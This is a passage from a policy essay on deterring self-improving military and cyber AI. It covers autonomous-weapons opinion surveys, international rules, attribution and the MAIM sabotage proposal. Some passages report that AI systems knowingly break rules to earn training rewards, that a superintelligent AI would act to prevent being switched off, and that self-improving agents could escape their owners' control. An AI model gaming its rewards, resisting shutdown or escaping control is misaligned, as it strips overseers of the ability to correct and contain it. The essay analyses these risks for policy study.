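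Experiments suggest that public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Horowitz gave randomly chosen groups of Americans different information before asking about these weapons. Support for developing them rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. People were also much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Both changes reflect the same competition and fear that push governments toward such weapons, so public opposition may be weakest when a government most wants to deploy them.

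In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka used a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans to test other reasons for opposition, including the risk of errors, the difficulty of assigning blame, and the idea that killing by machine violates human dignity. Attitudes depended most heavily on whether people thought an autonomous weapon would make more mistakes than one operated by a person. The study found more limited evidence that concern for dignity increased opposition.

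Young and Carpenter found in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) that Americans who had watched a greater number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may not have caused this opposition. The study did not assign viewing at random, so people who already disliked such weapons may have chosen or remembered different films.

None of these experiments asked about a weapon that changes itself, though their findings suggest two opposite reactions. A government could win support by saying that its weapon learns from mistakes and so makes fewer of them, a claim voters could not easily check. But that support could fall quickly after a visible failure, because nobody could promise that tomorrow's version would behave like the one just fixed. An experiment could test this by describing the same strike to every group and varying only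 whether the weapon's software was frozen, retrained by engineers or changing in flight.

The surveys also measure American opinion far better than Chinese or Russian opinion. Even in a democracy, voters may never learn that a secret cyber agency has used a self-improving system.

### Whether any rule reaches cyber operations

Cyber weapons will probably be the first to improve themselves, and the CCW texts fit them poorly. The September report defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes this definition and notes that it depends on what a system can do. An agent that could shut down a hospital's power and kill patients might therefore qualify. But most cyber agents steal or damage data, and a state could argue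 that deaths from a power cut are too indirect to count.

The definition could have more effect on learning software that supports a physical weapon. EJIL: Talk! argues that it may include separate sensors and analytical programs that feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting. A server that keeps learning and sends target data to drones would then be part of the weapon, even if the drones' own software never changed, and lawyers might have to review the server too. States have not agreed that the definition covers such systems.

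China's criteria require lethality, so they exclude nearly all cyber agents. The 2023 Political Declaration is broader because it covers military AI in general, not only weapons. Its advice on self-learning systems should apply to agents run by the armed forces of a state that has endorsed the declaration. It is less likely to apply to agents run by civilian intelligence agencies, which employ many of the best hackers.

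In 2015 a UN expert group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed on 11 voluntary rules for state conduct in cyberspace, one of which is that states should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. Russia had agreed to the rules, but its military intelligence released the NotPetya malware two years later. The rules concern what a state attacks and whom it harms, so they apply equally to a self-improving agent and to ordinary malware. They do not require the attacker to be able to predict or stop its program. The law of war, including its ban on indiscriminate attacks, also applies in armed conflict, but most cyber operations take place in peacetime.

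A workable rule for cyber agents might limit their spread instead of their learning. States could agree that an agent must stay within specified networks and shut down after a fixed date. Stuxnet's makers tried to do this for part of their program. Analysts who caught a copy could look for those limits in its code, which is easier than judging how much the agent had improved. The limits would have to be in code that the agent could not rewrite, and finding them in one copy would not prove that every other copy still had them.

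## Deterrence: retaliation and sabotage

A government that accepts no legal limits on its self-improving systems may still hold back because it fears what other states would do. Those states could try to deter it from attacking with such a system, or from building one that might give it a decisive strategic advantage. States usually try to prevent attacks by threatening retaliation, while the best-known proposal for preventing development relies on threats of sabotage. Cyber conflict offers some direct evidence about retaliation, but the case for sabotage is almost entirely theoretical.

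### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment means threatening an attacker with a loss larger than its gain. Suppose a state expects to gain 10 by attacking with a self-improving cyber agent, whether or not it is punished, and to lose 40 if the victim punishes it. If the chance of punishment is p, the attack is worth 10 − 40p, so the threat works only if the attacker thinks p is above 25%. To punish the attacker, the victim must identify it and then decide to respond. If the chance of identifying it is 50% and the chance of then responding is 40%, the chance of punishment is 20%. The attack is still worth 2, so deterrence fails.

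Better attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, could fix this. If the chance of identifying the attacker rose to 65%, punishment would be 26% likely, which is just enough to deter the attack. Threatening a harsher penalty is less dependable. If the victim doubled the threatened penalty to 80, but the attacker thought the victim was only 15% likely to impose it after identifying them, the expected penalty would fall from 8 to 6.

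In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller calls credibility the main challenge for threats of punishment. Nuclear threats partly overcome this problem because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. In one example, any chance of punishment above 1% would deter an attacker that stood to lose 1,000.

Deterrence by denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, so modest defences can make up for a weak threat. If defences stopped three attacks in ten, the expected gain would drop from 10 to 7. The expected penalty of 8 would then outweigh the gain, and the threat that failed before would work.

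Mueller points out that denial also fails when attacks cost almost nothing, because an attacker can then keep trying despite very poor odds. If each attempt by a cyber agent has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. An agent that learned from its failures would need fewer attempts. James Fearon, in the same collection, expects any leap in cyber attack to bring a leap in defence, such as the ability to find and close weaknesses quickly. He thinks the net effect is unclear when both sides have equally good AI.

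### Attribution and the excuse of malfunction

Investigators often identify hackers by habits such as which servers they rent, which tools they reuse and what hours they work. An agent that writes new tools for each network and works around the clock has fewer recognisable habits. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style. They also ask whom a victim should punish after an attack by an autonomous swarm with no clear operator.

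Anthropic could trace the 2025 espionage campaign partly because the hackers used its model and it could read their exchanges. Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no such record with a developer. But spies, defectors and intercepted orders can expose the people who launched an agent, however well the agent itself hides, and the choice of target often shows whose interests the attack served. Mueller also notes that attacks small enough to conceal or deny may have limited effects.

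A state might instead admit that the agent was its own and say it had malfunctioned. No government is publicly known to have given this explanation for an attack by AI, but India gave it for a missile that flew into Pakistan in March 2022 and crashed without killing anyone. Two days after the crash, India said that a technical malfunction had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint inquiry but did not retaliate. India later dismissed three air force officers.

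India's account was believable because the missile carried no warhead and its flight served no obvious purpose. The same excuse would persuade few people if an agent disabled a country's radar just before an invasion.

An attacker that claims its agent malfunctioned admits owning the agent but creates doubt about intent. In the punishment example, this would raise the chance of attribution from 50% to 100%. If it also cut the chance of a response from 40% to 15%, the overall chance of punishment would fall from 20% to 15%, and the attacker would do better by claiming an accident than by staying silent.

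Self-improvement makes an owner's excuse that the agent acted on its own more plausible, since the owner could truthfully say that nobody had approved its latest version. Investigators who recovered a copy might be able to show what the agent did, but they would need other evidence, such as orders to the unit that ran it, to show whether anyone had wanted it to.

Potential victims could announce in advance that they will hold a state responsible for whatever its AI agents do. This would remove the reward for faking a malfunction and give owners a selfish reason to keep their agents under control. But a government that kept its word would have to punish real accidents too, and during a crisis that could start a war neither side wanted.

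### The record in cyberspace

Threats of retaliation have done little to stop espionage, theft and limited sabotage through computer networks. Russia faced public blame, sanctions and indictments for releasing NotPetya, but only months or years later. An intelligence service that saw this could reasonably expect to get away with a similar attack.

Deterrence appears to have a better record against the most destructive attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observe that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, although American threats have never specified exactly what would provoke a response. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation. Ukraine could not threaten that in December 2015, when Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours.

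Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had major effects, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces, so severe, targeted damage seems hard to achieve. That difficulty, rather than fear of retaliation, may have protected the American grid. If so, self-improving agents could remove that protection.

Some evidence suggests that the restraint is at least partly a choice. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure for at least five years. The hackers had not used this access to cause disruption. They may have feared retaliation or been saving the access for a war.

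Deterrence of use is therefore probably strongest against a devastating peacetime attack by one nuclear power on another. It is much weaker against a small, deniable operation, which is how a state would probably first use a self-improving agent.

### From retaliation to prevention

Nuclear retaliation deters because the victim of a first strike can still hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets this out in a simple formula. An attacker that strikes first wins a prize worth V with probability π, suffers destruction D if the strike fails, and pays a cost I for trying. It breaks even when

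πV = (1 − π)D + I

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. If π, the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, is 50%, the prize must be worth at least 1,020 to justify the attack. If π is 90%, the prize must be worth only about 122. Well-hidden weapons keep π low, so neither side has a reason to strike and both can wait.

The model assumes that this protection disappears in a race to AGI, because the winner dominates the loser in every field, and if the winner's AI escapes control, the loser is ruined too. A state that is behind can no longer wait safely, so it has a motive to act before its rival finishes. Fearon would reject the assumption of total dominance, since he expects hidden nuclear weapons to survive AGI. But a government that believed the assumption might not want to rely on retaliating after its rival had won.

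### How sabotage is supposed to deter

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an answer in 2025, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
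2. Rivals would find both outcomes intolerable and would rather sabotage the project than let it finish.
3. They could do so, because the most advanced AI depends on large, vulnerable data centres.
4. A state that expects sabotage will not make an open bid for dominance, or will back down after the early attacks.

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely without human direction. This is the top rung on the ladder of self-modification. Rivals would respond in steps, each more damaging than the last.

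| Step | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies find out how far a project has got | It does no damage by itself |
| Covert sabotage | An insider or hidden program spoils a training run | Developers can return to an earlier copy |
| Open cyberattack | Hackers disable a data centre | The victim can repair it and retaliate |
| Physical strikes | Missiles hit data centres or their power supply | Nuclear powers could end up at war |
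| Wider hostilities | The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI | The risk of a general war is highest |

MAIM threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project before it can be used in an attack, rather than to punish an attack afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and argue that it can therefore work without attribution. A developer that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn who sabotaged it. This answers part of Wildeford and Delaney's critique, which compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence and found that it lacked clear attribution, visible attacks and assured retaliation.

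In an analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney separates a prediction and a recommendation that readers of the proposal had confused with each other. The prediction is that states will sabotage threatening projects anyway, so the regime arises by default. The recommendation is that governments should maintain the regime because it is the safest available path. Someone could accept the prediction and still regret that the regime will arise.

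Delaney tests the prediction by assuming that the United States leads in AI and China might sabotage its progress. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its actions will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

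### Whether a rival's lead would look like a mortal threat

The first premise depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely through espionage. But he points out that knowing what a system can do today is much easier than predicting how it will affect the balance of power. Many influential people in China also doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so its government might not be paying attention when they did.

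In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks the threat is less sudden than MAIM assumes. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, there would be no single moment when one state could gain complete dominance, and no obvious moment for its rivals to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. AI research has sped up since they wrote, which makes this harder to dismiss, although the research is not yet fully automated. Gradual progress is also reassuring only if both governments expect it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, but expect attacks to become much more likely if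 a rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

### Seeing the threshold in time

A threat of sabotage needs a red line that the rival must not cross. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that full automation of research is a poor red line. AI already speeds up research, and the speedup grows smoothly, so a developer could approach full automation in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Developers also cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training has ended.

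A foreign government would know less than the developers. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that MAIM relies on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. METR's review of Anthropic supports this argument, because its estimates of the speed-up varied widely even though Anthropic had let METR's researchers in. Spies would have worse information than METR and would have to make a more dangerous judgement.

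False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. If 5% of a rival's large AI projects were real attempts at recursive self-improvement, 1,000 projects would include 50 real attempts and 950 ordinary ones. Spies who flagged 90% of the real attempts and 10% of the ordinary projects would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot one down, and this uncertainty makes it more careful. Small early attacks could also show where a red line is.

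Ambiguous threats work better when the forbidden act is rare. NATO countries can see an aircraft cross a border, and Russia can easily keep its aircraft away. But AI companies improve their models every month for commercial reasons, so a vague threat against AI research would either cover most of what they do or leave them free to continue.

Inspections would help, and supporters of MAIM argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish another for crossing a line if it needs inspections to detect the crossing. It would have to threaten something else to get access, which looks more like blackmail than deterrence.

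He would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other states can monitor more easily. But such a limit would also delay the useful products of advanced AI, so governments would be less willing to accept it.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja list three weak points of frontier AI: data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, lax security at most laboratories, and fragile supply chains for the best chips. Protecting all of these would take time and money that a developer could otherwise spend on research.

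Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow an AI project down. Developers watch a training run closely and can restart it from a saved copy. He cites an estimate that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of a project's chips, and progress depended only on the number of chips, a year's work would take about six weeks longer. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI, and both kept making progress.

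Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had, so that the Pentagon would no longer trust the model with military work. This could weaken an AI-based attack without destroying any chips. The most extreme method he lists is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could damage electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years, but would also be an act of nuclear war.

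Sabotage becomes less effective as computing becomes more dispersed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the size of the data centre a project needs. If efficiency tripled each year, for example, a project that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. Better training methods would also let a developer spread those chips across many sites. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

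The owner of a self-improving project could also set thousands of AI agents to finding and fixing flaws in its own software, which would make cyberattacks harder just as rivals became most alarmed. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, rivals could stop the project only with missiles.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state much if sabotage would only make its project fail. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well try. Suppose a project would be worth 100 if it succeeded and costs 20 whether or not it does. If sabotage stops it with probability m, the attempt is worth 100(1 − m) − 20, so the state will try unless m is above 80%. If the saboteur also imposed a further loss of 50 whenever the sabotage succeeded, the threshold would fall to about 53%. States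 whose sabotage is unreliable are therefore tempted to add punishment, which brings the danger of a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be worthwhile even against a state determined to continue its project. The state would have to spend heavily to protect the project, and its rivals would learn that it was willing to defy them. Threats aimed at full recursion might also push the state towards less risky methods.

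### Whether the threats would start a war

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can deter sabotage too. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to weigh that risk before disabling an American data centre, and a missile strike would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer to accept the chance of American dominance. Most governments also now regard training AI as legitimate and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

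A state that started with small attacks could leave room for negotiation, but the risk of war would grow with each step. If each of the five steps from espionage to wider hostilities had an independent 10% chance of setting off a war, taking all five would create a 41% chance of war, compared with 19% for taking only the first two. The real chances would probably be lower for espionage and higher for missile strikes, so it matters a lot whether the early steps work.

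Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAIM makes striking first the central threat, whereas nuclear deterrence became stable because neither side could gain by doing so. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would study the other's research for signs of danger, knowing that a late response might be useless.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example of how that could go wrong. A state might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there, perhaps after the rival had begun to hide its work. They add that MAIM works only if leaders on both sides believe in it. A government that thought superintelligence was a fantasy would see no reason to stop its companies, and would take an attack on them as simple aggression.

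Supporters reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. Hendrycks and Khoja expect frightened states to consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. They argue that agreed red lines, inspections and gradual responses would make those states less likely to panic. They also consider a bid for total dominance itself aggression, so sabotage would be self-defence.

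This reply is stronger against critics who compare MAIM with a calm world than against Mazarr, who offers a different way to deal with the same fears. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their infrastructure and societies harder to disrupt. A state would have less reason to attack if it expected little benefit and certain retaliation.

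The two strategies give opposite advice on security. Under MAIM, governments should avoid protecting their AI projects so well that rivals feel shut out. According to Delaney, supporting MAIM implies building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and not pursuing the highest level of security for model weights. That is hard to reconcile with another part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy, which would keep powerful models away from terrorists, because a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can penetrate may not be able to keep everyone else out.

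Mueller accepts that a state cannot maximise both protection and vulnerability. He recommends starting with measures that help under either strategy, above all the ability to identify who is behind covert attacks.

MAIM could also encourage states to use self-improving AI offensively, which deterrence is supposed to prevent. To sabotage a well-defended project, a state would need an attacker that could get past unfamiliar defences, adapt to repairs and act quickly once an alarm came. A self-improving cyber agent would suit this task better than most alternatives. But the agent might enter networks full of advanced models and chips, where losing control of it would be especially dangerous. No source documents such a plan, but the incentive follows from the proposal.

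MAIM would restrain only projects that might produce superintelligence. A drone that learns in flight, or a small agent that rewrites its own tools, would be far too limited to provoke sabotage. States would have to use ordinary threats and defences to deter attacks with those systems.

### Accidents and actors with little to lose

Deterrence works by influencing people's decisions. If a flaw causes an AI agent to spread to the wrong network, there is no decision for a threat to change. Rendall and colleagues describe AI systems that already knowingly break rules to earn the rewards of their training, and a threat to bomb the capital of the state that owns such a system would give it no reason to stop. The evidence they cite includes an investigation of AI agents' behaviour in a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face.

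Threats can still make owners more careful. In the two-state game, a state benefited from deploying alone when the risk of an accident was below 10%. If the other state threatened to respond to an accident with a punishment as damaging as the accident, that threshold would fall to 5%. But a state acts on its own estimate of the risk, so one that wrongly estimated 3% would deploy anyway, and the punishment would come after the harm was done.

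A system that had escaped its owner would be harder to influence. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligent AI would have strong reasons to prevent people from switching it off, whatever its goals. If people and the AI each feared that the other would strike first, both might have an incentive to do so even though both preferred to cooperate. A threat could then increase the danger.

Deterring development could reduce the risk of losing control by giving researchers more time. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that rivals in a long standoff may train their AI to prevail over an enemy and seek power, which could make it harder to control. They cannot say which effect would be larger. Rendall and colleagues also warn that states become complacent when deterrence succeeds. States have come to treat nuclear deterrence as permanent because it has not yet failed.

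The threat of punishment also deters an attacker only if it has enough to lose. The attacker in the first example stood to gain 10 by attacking and lose 40 if punished. If it had only 8 to lose, it would attack even if punishment were certain. A leader facing defeat or overthrow may be in this position, as may an armed group with no territory. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

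Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups than about states. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. If a million people could launch a destructive cyber agent, a threat that deterred 99.9% of them would still leave a thousand undeterred. Against those people, governments would have to rely on denial, which means keeping the most capable systems out of reach, repairing software quickly, and ensuring that hospitals and power companies can keep working after an attack succeeds.
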